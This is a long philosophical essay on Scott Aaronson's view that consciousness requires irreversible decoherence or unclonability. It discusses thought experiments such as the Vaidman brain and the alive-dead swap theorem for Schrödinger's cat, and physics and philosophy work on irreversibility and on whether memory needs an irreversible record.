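Aaronson's favorite puzzle comes from his former student Andy Drucker. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, a method first discovered by Craig Gentry that lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. In the puzzle, someone encrypts a simulated brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. If experience depends only on computation, the machine may still be producing a person's thoughts. Under Aaronson's condition, however, a conscious simulation would have to amplify microscopic fluctuations.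 There is no reason to assume that these are encrypted too, and they would leak information about what is going on inside. A completely encrypted simulation would therefore not be conscious under his condition.

The condition would also avoid a problem raised by Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in the nearly empty space of the distant future. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny but nonzero probability of finding one there with exactly a given person's current perceptions and memories. If empty space lasts for ever, there will be infinitely many such brains for every ordinary person, and she should apparently conclude that she is one. If consciousness requires decoherence, Boltzmann brains aren't conscious, so she can't be one. Aaronson notes that Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argued that the late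 universe will settle into an unchanging state, and that a nonzero probability of finding a brain in that state doesn't mean there is one, because nobody is there to measure it.

Aaronson thinks someone should refuse a painless death on Earth even if a description of her brain is emailed to Mars and a machine there builds a copy, because no direct causal link connects the copy's exact physical state to hers. Quantum teleportation could in principle transfer her exact state, but it would destroy the original, so there would never be two of her.

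The puzzles that Aaronson's condition solves support it less than their number suggests. Most of them involve minds that someone can copy, rerun or reverse, and any rule that denies consciousness to such minds solves all of those. Seth's view that consciousness depends on being alive would also resolve the computer cases. If Boddy, Carroll and Pollack are right, Boltzmann brains may need no rule about consciousness. Aaronson's condition still has some advantages over its rivals, since it is based on a physical difference between brains and computers, requires no new physics and could turn out to be false.

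A functionalist can also accept that three runs produce three minds and that the encrypted brain thinks in secret. These answers to the puzzles are strange but not contradictory. One commenter, Resuna, pointed out that questions about running many copies of a mind arise even without quantum mechanics. Resuna also argued that horrible moral consequences would not be a fault in the theory.

Aaronson argues partly from ethics. A copyable program can be restored after someone harms it, so it is not obvious what it would mean to murder it. He proposes treating this moral difference as a sign that the program may not be conscious at all. This looks like deriving facts from values. He replies that questions about which things are conscious may have been about value all along, because they are so entangled with other moral questions and may have no bearing on ordinary factual ones. A commenter, David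 C, could not see how "Am I conscious?" could be anything but a factual question with an obvious answer. His point seems right, and it applies to the simulated person too. If she is in pain, that is a fact for her, even if the operator has a backup.

### The Vaidman brain

A quantum computer might be able to report a simulated person's answer to a question while hardly ever running the simulation. Aaronson adapts the idea from the Vaidman bomb, a thought experiment in which a package may contain a bomb that goes off if anyone checks for it. The computer creates a superposition of checking and not checking, in which checking has a small amplitude ε. An amplitude is a number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of finding that alternative. The computer repeats this step 1/ε times.

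If there is no bomb, nothing disturbs the superposition, and each step adds about ε to the amplitude for checking until it is close to 1, after about 1/ε steps. If there is a bomb, each step has a probability of ε² of setting it off, and when it doesn't go off, the amplitude returns to zero. The total risk over all the steps is therefore about (1/ε) × ε² = ε. A measurement at the end shows whether the amplitude has built up, and so whether there is a bomb.

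In the "Vaidman brain", a simulated brain that answers a yes-or-no question replaces the package, and "yes" corresponds to a bomb. The method works only if a "yes" leaves a record that breaks up the superposition and the machine completely uncomputes the simulation after a "no".

| ε | Number of queries | Probability of a run at each query | Total probability of a run if the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
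| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The operator can make the total as small as she likes by using more queries, but only if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the amplitude for running the simulation grows with each query. With ε = 0.01, it reaches about 0.5 by the fiftieth query, or a probability of about a quarter. Over all hundred queries, these probabilities add up to the equivalent of roughly 30 complete runs, whereas asking the question directly would have taken one.

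Aaronson asks whether the person who answered "yes" was conscious only in the small part of the quantum state where the simulation ran, or whether the entire system was conscious. His proposal implies that she was not conscious in any part of the state, because the method works only if the simulation is protected from decoherence.

A commenter called Stephen proposed using the Vaidman brain to find out whether a plan would make people suffer, without causing that suffering in a simulation. Someone could test the plan by simulating everyone it affects, but if sufficiently detailed simulations are conscious, the simulated people would experience any suffering the test predicts.

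This works best if the question is "Does anyone suffer?" If the answer is "yes", the probability that the suffering occurs is only ε, and if it is "no", the simulation runs many times but nobody suffers in it. Other questions are riskier, such as whether the plan does more harm than good. Even if the answer is "no", some people may have suffered in the simulation, and with ε = 0.01, their suffering would have occurred the equivalent of 30 times.

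Aaronson liked the suggestion but asked who would decide on an acceptable value of ε. If ten billion simulated people would suffer, even an ε of one in a billion leaves an expected ten sufferers, and reaching that ε takes a billion queries. A worse possibility is that amplitudes don't matter morally and a simulation counts in full if it runs in any part of the quantum state. The method would then make its victims suffer a billion times, compared with once in an ordinary simulation. He also considered adding code to remove the suffering without changing the behaviour. If that were easy, he asked, how confident could anyone be that there was suffering before? He used these questions to lead into his own view that the precaution is unnecessary because an ordinary digital simulation wouldn't suffer either.

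### How the view developed

Aaronson says he firmly believed the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the physicist Hugh Everett for seven or eight years. Dennett holds that a mind is a particular kind of computation. In Everett's account, decoherence splits the world into branches that no longer affect each other, so one mind can become two. Aaronson traces his doubts partly to Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, which he read in draft in 2001. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and starts one copy of a simulated person if it lands tails, or a hundred copies if it lands heads. Should a copy who knows this put the probability of heads at 1/2 or at 100/101? Aaronson was comfortable with neither answer. He later worked on quantum money, which uses the no-cloning theorem to prevent counterfeiting, and he thought it would be a waste if nature used unclonable information for nothing more fundamental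 than that.

In 2013 Aaronson published *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an 85-page essay. A forum post, *[link] Scott Aaronson on free will*, highlights its suggestion that the laws of physics forbid perfect copies of a person but not of a digital upload. The poster enjoyed the essay but found its arguments completely unconvincing. Aaronson has said that in the essay he was most concerned with the implication for free will, whereas the 2014 talk concentrated on consciousness.

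Aaronson suggested a stricter condition in *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a symposium in Minnesota in May 2016. A conscious being, he suggested, must amplify microscopic details that have gone unmeasured and unrecorded since the very early universe. He reasoned that someone who knew the complete quantum state of everything that could have influenced a decision could predict it, so a person is unpredictable only if others' ignorance of those influences extends back to the beginning of the universe. He praised Penrose for being almost alone among AI sceptics in naming a physical property that could set brains apart. He ended the talk by saying that on his view there might be nothing it is like to be an AI program, but that he would play it safe and not delete the last copy.

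His later statements emphasize copying more than decoherence. In an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in January 2019, he observed that brain states, unlike those of traditional computers, are not obviously copyable. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, called it odd to connect human specialness with unclonability and unpredictability. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Metaphysical Spouting’ Category*, mentions another podcast he recorded in January 2026 on consciousness, free will and brain uploading, but does not restate his position.

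Aaronson's fullest recent account is *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, from February 2024, when he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In it, he asked what would still be special about people if AI could do every task as well as they can. He still regarded the clean layer as an open question, and thought that quantum details might matter for personal identity and "conceivably even consciousness", but he did not repeat the claim that consciousness requires irreversible decoherence. He proposed that developers train AI systems to protect intelligent beings that nobody can copy or back up, because such beings get only one chance.

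Ben Standeven, a commenter, objected that this would give bacteria and quantum computers the same value as humans. Aaronson replied that he values a "well-marbled" combination of intelligence and unclonability, in which the two are hard to separate. A digital program that takes random input from a quantum-scale lava lamp wouldn't qualify, because it would be just as intelligent with the lamp disconnected. This standard excludes bacteria, which are not intelligent, but it is less clear that it excludes an intelligent program on a quantum computer whose starting state nobody knows. The 2014 condition excluded that machine because it doesn't decohere.

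## What "irreversible" has to mean

The decoherence condition requires something irreversible to happen in a conscious system, but irreversibility is hard to find in the basic laws of physics. Those laws are very nearly one-to-one, so a process generally has an inverse that would undo it. If someone burns a book, the ash, the smoke and the light from the flames together still determine every word on its pages.

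A commenter called francis argued that in quantum theory as it stands, irreversible decoherence only reflects people's lack of control over the surroundings, and Aaronson agreed completely. Some physicists would dispute the starting point. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (Steane, 2026) describes a view on which the basic equation for any system should include the loss of information to the surroundings, and reversible behaviour is only an approximation. On that view, irreversible processes are everywhere and the condition needs no special explanation. On the usual view, "irreversible" has to mean something weaker than "without an inverse".

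### Four senses of the word

In everyday speech, a process is irreversible, or practically irreversible, if reversing it would take far too much effort. The operator in the ten-minute example can return a desktop machine to S0 but can't gather up the traces in the room, so the run as a whole is practically irreversible. But this sense depends on her equipment, and a person's pain shouldn't become doubtful because someone elsewhere has bought better instruments.

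A process is circuit-irreversible if any quantum circuit that undid it would need more gates than anyone could ever build. This definition doesn't depend on today's technology, but a simulation of a person run as a circuit doesn't meet it, because the inverse of a circuit has as many gates as the circuit itself, whether that is 10²⁰ or any other number. Returning the desktop machine's room to its earlier state would take far more gates, because the circuit would have to act on every air molecule and every photon that escaped.

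Horizon irreversibility depends on cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so there is a distance, the cosmic event horizon, beyond which nothing that happens can ever affect us. A photon that leaves the Earth unobstructed will eventually be out of reach for good. Steane notes that the effects of an event need only travel halfway to its horizon before the alternatives can no longer be brought together to interfere. Some of the heat from the desktop machine will end up as radiation in space and travel that far. An ideally isolated quantum computer sends out nothing that depends on the person's states.

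A process is factually irreversible as long as nothing ever actually reverses it. Steane thinks this is enough for physics, and that people assume it whenever they talk about what has happened. By his definition, there is a "permanent record" if one quantum bit escapes from a system and no later process anywhere ever combines the influence of that bit, or of anything it goes on to affect, with the influence of the rest of the system. The escaped bit might be one photon that nobody could find or copy, so a permanent record in this sense may be only a trace that never comes back.

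| Sense | Desktop machine, memory returned to S0 | Isolated quantum computer, run back to S0 | Isolated quantum computer, never run back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Circuit | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Horizon | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Factual | Irreversible | Reversible | Irreversible |

Factual irreversibility differs from the other senses in the last column. If an operator leaves the isolated machine at Sn and never returns, that alone makes the run factually irreversible, so a present fact about the person would depend on the future.

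### Reviving the cat

In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom and a device that releases poison if the atom decays. If the box is perfectly isolated, quantum mechanics describes the cat after a while as a superposition of alive and dead. In response to physicists' joke that no ethics board would approve the experiment, Aaronson says it involves no cruelty at all, because anyone able to complete it could also bring the cat back.

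Aaronson argues that to show the cat was in a superposition, and not simply alive or dead, the experimenter has to make the two alternatives interfere, which means bringing them to a common state. Suppose an operation U does this to the live cat and an operation V does it to the dead one. She can then turn a dead cat into a live one by applying V to reach the common state and then the inverse of U. Killing normally means doing something irreversible, so he asks in what sense this cat was ever dead.

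The physicist Leonard Susskind, motivated by quantum gravity, wanted to know how closely the two abilities are related. Aaronson (2020) announced an answer in *The Necromancy-Hardness of the Schrödinger's Cat Experiment*, and Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020) gave the proof in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*. They found that the two tasks take the same number of gates, up to a constant factor, with one exception.

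The core of the proof takes only a few lines. There are two equal superpositions of the live and the dead cat, which differ in a sign:

|plus⟩ = (|alive⟩ + |dead⟩)/√2

|minus⟩ = (|alive⟩ − |dead⟩)/√2

Telling these two apart is essentially the same task as showing that the cat is in a superposition. A cat with an even chance of being alive or dead gives the same measurement statistics as a cat with an even chance of being in |plus⟩ or |minus⟩. An instrument that can tell those two states apart would therefore report "plus" every time for |plus⟩, but only half the time for a cat that is simply alive or dead.

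Suppose there is a circuit A that tells them apart. It turns |plus⟩ into a state whose first bit is 0 and |minus⟩ into a state whose first bit is 1, and it may do anything to the remaining bits, so call what it leaves there g and h. The dead cat is itself a combination of plus and minus, namely (|plus⟩ − |minus⟩)/√2. Applying A to it gives

(|0⟩|g⟩ − |1⟩|h⟩)/√2

A single gate can flip the sign of every alternative in which the first bit is 1:

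(|0⟩|g⟩ + |1⟩|h⟩)/√2

Now run A backward. The first term becomes |plus⟩ again and the second becomes |minus⟩, which leaves

(|plus⟩ + |minus⟩)/√2 = |alive⟩

The same three steps turn the live cat into the dead one. The procedure uses twice as many gates as A, plus one. It has the same structure as Bennett's compute, copy and uncompute, with a sign flip in place of the copy.

The other direction starts with a circuit that swaps alive and dead. The swap leaves |plus⟩ unchanged and turns |minus⟩ into its own negative. We put an extra bit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and perform the swap only in the alternative where the extra bit is 1. If the cat was in |minus⟩, that alternative picks up a minus sign, which we can detect by applying a Hadamard gate to the extra bit and measuring it.

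An imperfect ability to do one thing gives an imperfect ability to do the other. Let a be the amplitude with which a circuit takes alive to dead, and b the amplitude with which it takes dead to alive. Aaronson and colleagues show that one use of the circuit, controlled by an extra bit, distinguishes plus from minus with a bias of

Δ = |a + b|/2

where the bias is the difference between the probabilities of answering "plus" in the two cases. Conversely, a test with bias Δ yields a swapping circuit for which |a + b|/2 equals Δ. For the circuit in their proof, this means that a test with a bias of 0.1 would revive the cat with a probability of at least 1 in 100. An earlier argument by Yakir Aharonov and Daniel Rohrlich had reached a weaker conclusion, that the ability to measure the cat in this way would allow someone to revive it half the time.

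These figures are the best possible in general. A circuit that takes alive to dead perfectly, but takes dead to something unrelated to either, has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a bias of one half. For some pairs of states, doing noticeably better takes more than about 2^(n/3) gates, where n is the number of quantum bits. With 300 quantum bits, that is on the order of 10³⁰ gates. The proof doesn't rely on any of the unproved conjectures common in the theory of computation.

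The exception concerns the converse, that the ability to swap two states gives the ability to detect their superposition. A circuit might take alive to dead and dead to *minus* alive. Then a = 1 and b = −1, the bias is zero, and the swap doesn't help detect the superposition. Some pairs of states are easy to swap with the minus sign and exponentially hard to swap without it. But the two states in such a pair must be hard to tell from each other, and a live cat is easy to tell from a dead one. The experimenter could check which she has and correct the sign, a point the paper credits to Edward Witten, so for cats the equivalence holds in both directions.

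"Alive" and "dead" here each refer to one exact state of every atom in the cat, so the theorem doesn't provide a general way to revive dead cats. Killing a cat is easier than reviving one because its atoms can form a dead cat in vastly more ways than a live one.

The result also applies to people. In a variant called Wigner's friend, the box contains a human observer, and Aaronson and colleagues note that if Wigner can detect that his friend is in a superposition, he can also swap his friend's mental states. In the ten-minute case, S0 replaces "alive" and Sn replaces "dead". Anyone who could show that the computer was in a superposition of S0 and Sn could also take the person from the end of her ten minutes back to the beginning. So detecting a mind in a superposition of suffering and not suffering requires being able to undo the suffering.

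That helps Aaronson less than it seems to. Permanence is part of what people mean by death, so a death that someone can reverse at will may not count as one. But pain doesn't have to be permanent to count as pain, since a headache that a pill removes was still a headache. The theorem is only about what an experimenter could do to the person, not what the person felt.

The theorem also doesn't make circuit irreversibility a firm barrier. Earlier work by Aaronson and Susskind suggests that a simple state can become too complex for any feasible circuit to undo, but the proof has the state evolve for an exponentially long time and relies on an assumption about complexity classes. Ten minutes of brain activity involves an enormous number of particles, but not an exponentially long time. An ordinary dead cat stays dead for a reason closer to why nobody can unscramble an egg. Aaronson and colleagues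 call such tasks "thermodynamics-hard" and point out that detecting the superposition would then be just as hard. This is still practical irreversibility, though the theorem makes it more precise.

### A universe that reflects everything back

Aaronson wants "irreversible" to mean more than "hard to reverse in practice," but members of his audience explained early in the talk why he might not get that. If a boundary that reflects everything surrounded the solar system, as in Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*, everything inside would evolve reversibly. Anti-de Sitter space, a kind of spacetime known to physicists, has a boundary that behaves this way. If the number of distinguishable states inside were also finite, the alternatives that decoherence had separated would eventually recombine, then separate and recombine infinitely many times.

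No decoherence inside the box is ever final. If consciousness requires final decoherence, nobody inside the box is conscious, including people who go to work, fall in love and break their legs exactly as we do. They would find reversing any of this as impractical as we do, and no circuit they could build would reverse it. Their lives are reversible only under the horizon and factual senses of "irreversible".

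Aaronson answers that we don't seem to live in such a box. Observations suggest that the universe is approaching de Sitter space, in which a positive cosmological constant keeps the expansion accelerating and creates a horizon. He speculates that decoherence is irreversible for us because the records of what someone did are heading for that horizon at the speed of light, and nobody can overtake them. He mentions that Raphael Bousso and Susskind had explored a similar idea.

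This gives the condition a definite physical meaning, but it has a serious drawback, because whether a woman with a broken leg is in pain would then depend on the large-scale fate of space. Aaronson doesn't accept that a surprise in cosmology could show that none of us had ever been conscious. If the cosmological constant turned out to be negative, or about to become so, he says we should conclude that his proposal had failed. That is sensible, but it means he is more certain that humans are conscious than that consciousness has any connection to horizons. A defender of the simulated person can therefore ask why we should have to establish that connection before accepting that she is in pain. Aaronson also reluctantly accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether something met the condition.

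A commenter called wolfgang challenged the reply further by imagining a large quantum computer with a channel through which photons can escape into space. A radioactive device randomly sets the position of a mirror at the end of the channel. In one position, the mirror sends the photons back into the machine, where everything becomes reversible again. In the other, it lets them escape. He asked whether the computer is conscious half the time.

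Aaronson answered that the computer isn't conscious in either case. He took the fact that someone *could* have restored everything as a clue that there was no consciousness, even if the photons do escape. He acknowledged that this would mean humans were never conscious if advanced aliens could enclose the Earth in a reflecting boundary, even if the aliens never come. He preferred to conclude that his view would be wrong if aliens could do this without cutting up anyone's brain.

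This answer doesn't quite fit the one about the horizon. When wolfgang's mirror is out of the way, the photons never come back, so by the standard in the talk, that decoherence is as irreversible as any. Aaronson's reply to wolfgang also requires that nobody could have prevented it. Whether that holds depends on what "could" covers, since nobody can chase a photon, but a mirror already in place can return it. With this added requirement, people are conscious only if nobody can build a good enough mirror. Aaronson expected that even thick mirrors around the Earth would disintegrate or leak information long before the alternatives recombined, and he invited his readers to check this with a quick calculation.

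### Whether anything large and warm can be isolated

The objection from the closed box and Aaronson's argument about the cat both depend on the assumption that someone could isolate a living creature well enough to see interference. Steane, a physicist at Oxford, doubts this. He objects to calling the obstacles "technical difficulties" because the phrase implies we know that technology could overcome them.

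He takes a cat of 4 kg in a superposition of two places 10 cm apart for one second. Gravity pulls along the line between the two places, so the two alternatives differ in energy, and a phase builds up between them:

phase = mgΔx t/ħ

where m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, Δx the separation, t the time and ħ the reduced Planck constant. A change of π in this phase turns alive plus dead into alive minus dead, which is the very difference that circuit A has to detect. Setting the change equal to π gives

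Δg = πħ/(mΔx t) ≈ 10⁻³³ m/s²

An experimenter who doesn't know or control gravity to that precision will see no interference, because the phase will vary unpredictably from one run to the next.

The air in the box is far more sensitive to changes in gravity than the cat, because each collision between molecules magnifies small differences in their paths. Steane calculates that a change in g of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m/s² substantially alters the motion of a gas after about 50 collisions, or ten nanoseconds. A single hydrogen atom moving by a nanometre on the other side of the Milky Way would be enough. Shielding doesn't obviously solve the problem. Any instrument that steadied the gravitational field would have to be about as sensitive to it as the cat is. It would therefore respond to the cat's own gravity, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ m/s² at 10 cm, and become part of the system that needs isolating. Even if the shielding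 worked, the experimenter would still have to reverse the motion of some 10²⁶ water molecules.

Physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity, and Steane considers it an open question whether anyone could build the apparatus even in principle. Knight (2020) goes further in *Macroscopic Quantum Superpositions Cannot Be Measured, Even in Principle*. He relies on estimates of how far apart two alternative positions of an object can be and still interfere. For a bowling ball in deep space, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang limits this to about 10⁻¹⁴ metres. Knight infers that, at any time, large objects have already fixed one another's positions, so no observer can ever find one in a superposition. But he rules out shielding by argument, without a calculation, and his case depends on large objects being in two places at once.

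A simulation doesn't need that. The simulated cat has no weight, and the states S0 and Sn differ in the values of bits, which a designer can store without moving anything heavy. Chaos inside the simulation doesn't make the machine fragile either. Simulated air molecules collide just as chaotically as real ones, but the computer calculates their motion from numbers in memory, and a hydrogen atom on the far side of the galaxy doesn't change those numbers unless it disturbs the hardware enough to cause an error.

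Quantum error-correcting codes deal with such errors by spreading each bit of the simulation over many physical quantum bits, so that its value can't be read from any small group of them. A disturbance that reaches only a few of them therefore carries away no information about the simulated person, and regular checks locate the damage so that the machine can repair it. Aaronson contrasts a brain or a burning book with a computer cooled to a millionth of a kelvin and designed from the start to avoid decoherence, with codes to handle whatever remains. Steane's figures therefore make it doubtful that anyone could uncompute ten minutes of a living person's life, but they don't rule out doing so for a simulated person.

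The physicist David Deutsch proposed a similar escape for the cat experiment, replacing the cat with a quantum computer advanced enough to count as an observer. Steane objects that this assumes what is in dispute. On the single-world view he defends, a definite outcome occurs only where nobody controls the process well enough to reverse it, so what happens in the controlled machine would not count as an observation. Aaronson says something very similar about experience. Neither denies that such a machine could run.

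### Where the irreversibility has to occur

An error-corrected computer constantly does something irreversible in the horizon sense. Each error check writes its result into fresh bits, which the machine must later erase. Erasing them produces heat, which carries information about the errors out of the laboratory and eventually into space. Aaronson would say this doesn't count, because the simulated person's own states never decohere. The condition must therefore specify the boundary of the conscious system as well as the sense of "irreversible".

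Luke Somers, who commented on Aaronson's talk, built an example around this boundary. His quantum computer has three parts, each much larger than the one before:

- Alice, a simulated person.
- Alice's Room, a store of blank bits in which she dumps the waste from her thinking.
- A separate heat sink that serves only for error correction.

Alice computes with steps that lose information from her point of view. Whenever she needs a blank bit, she takes a 0 from the Room and gives back a bit that may be 0 or 1. Alice and her Room together are perfectly reversible, much as Bennett's machine is reversible together with its log, but Alice alone is not. If the Room fills up and she draws a 1 where she needs a 0, her gates give wrong results, and she becomes confused or dies, roughly as a person would in a sealed room that kept getting hotter.

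After Alice has been running for a while, a quantum coin flip determines what happens next. On one result, the Room releases its waste into outer space and her past becomes irreversible. On the other, the machine runs Alice and the Room backward to their starting state. Somers points out that the events before the coin flip are the same events in both cases, not merely similar ones. He calls it nonsense to say that the coin flip determines whether Alice was conscious during them.

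Aaronson didn't reply to this example, but his answer to wolfgang suggests he would say Alice isn't conscious in either case, since the machine could have reversed her. That avoids the absurdity about the coin but creates another. Suppose an engineer connects the Room permanently to outer space, so that it is always clean and nobody could ever recover the waste. Until the point when the Room would otherwise have run out of blank bits, Alice draws the same bits and goes through the same states as before. Yet she now produces irreversible decoherence and, if she has no clean digital abstraction layer, might be conscious, only because of what her Room is connected to.

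Somers proposes that only local irreversibility matters. A conscious system has to expel waste into something outside itself, but what happens to the waste afterwards makes no difference. On this view, people in a closed box with a reflecting boundary would be conscious for as long as they had somewhere to put their heat. The heat would kill them long before the box returned to anything like its starting state, so almost all of the box's history would contain no consciousness, because everyone in it would be dead.

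The local version is easier to believe than the one about horizons, but it no longer rules out consciousness in a simulation that will be uncomputed, as Aaronson wanted the condition to do. An isolated quantum computer that simulates a person and keeps the log in a separate part of its memory has an Alice and a Room, so the person could be conscious even though the operator is about to uncompute her. The boundary between Alice and the Room also depends partly on how the simulation is described. A programmer could write the same simulation in logically reversible steps that produce no log, or could move the log into the block of memory that holds the person. The person would have the same thoughts in the same order, but there would be no separate Room to receive her waste. Somers would need a reason for where to draw the boundary around Alice, and it would have to come from what makes something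 a mind, since the physics of the machine allows the boundary to go anywhere.

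## Whether experience needs an irreversible record

Memory might give Somers a reason for drawing the boundary around Alice. A mind has to hold on to what has just happened to it, and some physicists have argued that nothing can do this without an irreversible process. If they are right, something close to the decoherence condition follows from an ordinary fact about minds. The argument has three premises:

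1. An experience lasts at least a moment, and having it requires memory of the earlier part of that moment.
2. Memory requires a record, meaning a trace that is stable and can be copied.
3. Making a record requires an irreversible process.

A simulated person would then feel nothing during a run in which every step is reversible. Aaronson doesn't argue this way, but Nathan Montgomery nearly did in a comment on Aaronson's talk. He thought nothing could be conscious without memory. He guessed that forming memories has to be irreversible, because otherwise he couldn't see how people would be aware of the order in which things had happened to them.

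Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that a conscious system must increase entropy somewhere, not that its records must travel toward a cosmic horizon.

### What a moment of pain has to hold on to

The first premise is plausible. If a single instant could hurt by itself, a machine paused mid-run would go on hurting for as long as it stayed paused. Most functionalists would say that pain is something a system does over time. To feel a pain throb, a person must retain something from the instant before. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), the physicist Carlo Rovelli similarly describes brains as relying on traces of the past stored as memories and skills.

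The second premise also seems right, as long as the record doesn't have to last. *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* describes human memory as a physical system whose present state gives statistical information about something else at a different time. That description doesn't require the information to survive for even a minute.

Aaronson illustrates the question with a story he heard from the physicist John Preskill. In the far future, engineers build a quantum computer that can pass for a human in conversation, and they ask it to factor a 10,000-digit number. Afterwards they ask whether it felt itself branch into many copies or remain a single consciousness. The computer thinks for a while and says it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

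The joke fits the way quantum computers work. Any memory that differed between the alternatives would have spoiled the interference, so the machine had to clear it before producing its answer. But the first premise only requires memory *during* the calculation, and the computer could have had that memory and then lost it. Similarly, the simulated person at S0 has no memory of her ten minutes, but in minute nine she remembered minute eight.

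### Whether recording has to be irreversible

The third premise has had distinguished supporters, including Stephen Hawking. Maroney (2007), in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, quotes his claim that total entropy increases whenever a computer records something in memory. One common argument for this claim is that a realistic memory must be reusable, reusing it means erasing what it held, and erasing releases heat, according to Landauer's result.

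In *Memory and entropy* (2020), Rovelli models how traces form in nature. He imagines heavy balls flying around a room where several pendulums hang almost at rest. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging, so anyone who later sees one pendulum swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it. In reverse, a swinging pendulum would meet a ball that happens to absorb nearly all its energy. This is so improbable that Rovelli calls a trace an irreversible phenomenon.

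Three conditions are enough to produce such traces. The two systems must interact only rarely, the balls must have more energy on average than the pendulums, and the pendulums must take a long time to settle down again. If a collision passes energy ΔE to a pendulum, entropy eventually rises by about

ΔS ≈ ΔE/Tₘ − ΔE/Tₑ

where Tₘ is the temperature of the pendulums and Tₑ that of the balls. Dividing ΔS by Boltzmann's constant gives the most information that the pendulums can store in this way. With the balls at 600 kelvin and the pendulums at 300, a single bit would need at least 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is twice Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin.

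Entropy rises by this amount only eventually, once friction has turned the pendulum's swing into heat, and by then the trace has faded. Rovelli wants to explain why the world contains so many traces that nobody planted on purpose, and he says he isn't trying to characterise memory in general. A programmer who gives a simulated person a memory does plant the traces on purpose. Rovelli's three conditions are sufficient for traces, but he doesn't say they are necessary.

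A reversible machine can do this without erasing anything. Suppose a burn sets one bit of the simulation to 1 at step 100, and a controlled-NOT gate copies that bit onto a blank register. At step 200, another part of the program reads the register, and the simulated person thinks that the burn still hurts. The register has held its value for a hundred steps, and the program could have copied that value onto any number of other blank bits. The register is therefore a record as the second premise defines it, even though every step that produced it has an inverse.

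Maroney reaches the same conclusion from thermodynamics, arguing that a system can in principle acquire information without generating heat. He thinks people link memory with entropy because both involve correlations. When a computer learns something, its memory becomes correlated with its surroundings in a way it can use, whereas rising entropy leaves objects correlated in microscopic ways that nobody can use any more. Losing a usable correlation is forgetting, so on his account a rise in entropy resembles forgetting more than learning.

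A defender of the third premise can reply that somebody had to blank the registers first. According to the 2021 paper *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, this reply comes from the physicist David Wolpert, who distinguished a type of memory that, like a photograph, needs preparation before it can record anything. He argued that preparing such memories in the real world always increases entropy overall. But the machine's owner prepared the registers before S0. The machine that never ran the simulation needed the same preparation, and uncomputing makes the registers blank again, ready for another run. The decoherence condition requires something irreversible to happen as part of the conscious system's own operation, and preparing the registers isn't part of that operation.

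Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, show that the registers don't even have to be blank. A row of controlled-NOT gates flips each memory bit whose matching input bit is 1. If the memory starts in a known but jumbled state, applying the starting pattern again recovers the input:

| Stage | Bits |
|---|---|
| Memory before recording | 1011 |
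| Input | 0110 |
| Memory after recording | 1101 |
| Memory after flipping the bits where the starting pattern had a 1 | 0110 |

Whatever reads the memory has to allow for the pattern 1011, but the same reader then works for every possible input.

### What memory needs instead

If memory can be reversible, it is puzzling that people remember the past and not the future. To explore this, Mlodinow and Brun imagine a sealed vessel whose two halves are joined by a narrow gap. Most of the particles start on the left. A turnstile in the gap turns one way when a particle crosses to the right and the other way when one crosses back, so its position records the net number of crossings. Every motion in the vessel is reversible, including the turnstile's.

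If one knows where the turnstile will be at some later time, its current position also determines how many particles *will* cross before then. Mlodinow and Brun argue that this isn't a memory of the future because a memory must be able to record more than one thing. A camera chip that worked for only one exact scene, and had to be replaced whenever a leaf moved, would hardly count as a memory.

The turnstile passes this test only as a memory of the past. If someone nudges the particles at the start, the crossings change, but the turnstile still counts them correctly. If someone nudges the particles at the end and works out what must have come before, almost any change leads back to a history in which they were never gathered on the left. The supposed memory of the future fits only one exact arrangement of particles. Mlodinow and Brun conclude that memories point in the direction of increasing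 entropy even when the memory is perfectly reversible. Their definition covers only classical systems, though they expect the idea to carry over to quantum ones.

This suggests a weaker third premise, that memory needs a special starting point from which things can spread out. The simulated person has such a starting point, since at S0 her memory is ready to record whatever happens to her, and a slightly different burn would leave a slightly different record.

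Later work doesn't restore the stronger premise. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, distinguish three types of memory system. Two can provide knowledge of both past and future. Every real example of the third relies on the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of entropy to increase. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* illustrates the difference with the weather. A forecast is a computer-type memory, in which the state of the atmosphere at another time is calculated from detailed knowledge of its present state. A weather record is a photograph-type memory, which people can keep for thousands of years without understanding meteorology.

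The simulated person's memory of the burn is more like the weather record, so it probably does depend on the second law, through the preparation of her registers. That dependence doesn't make the act of recording irreversible. Physicists disagree about how much the second law can explain about memory. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* holds that the second law is insufficient by itself to fix memory's direction. In *Why We Can’t Remember the Future*, Ball reports that the physicist Lorenzo Maccone had doubts about an argument in which the memory tracks a system only forward in time, because this seemed to him to assume an arrow of time without saying so.

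Maroney leaves one way to defend the view that experience needs irreversibility. He argues that any computation possible in a universe where entropy increases is also possible in one where it decreases. If people's sense of time nevertheless depends on rising entropy, it can't come from the brain's information processing. It might come from the brain's chemistry, which needs a constant flow of energy. At least one aspect of experience would then depend on something that a computer's logical states don't determine.

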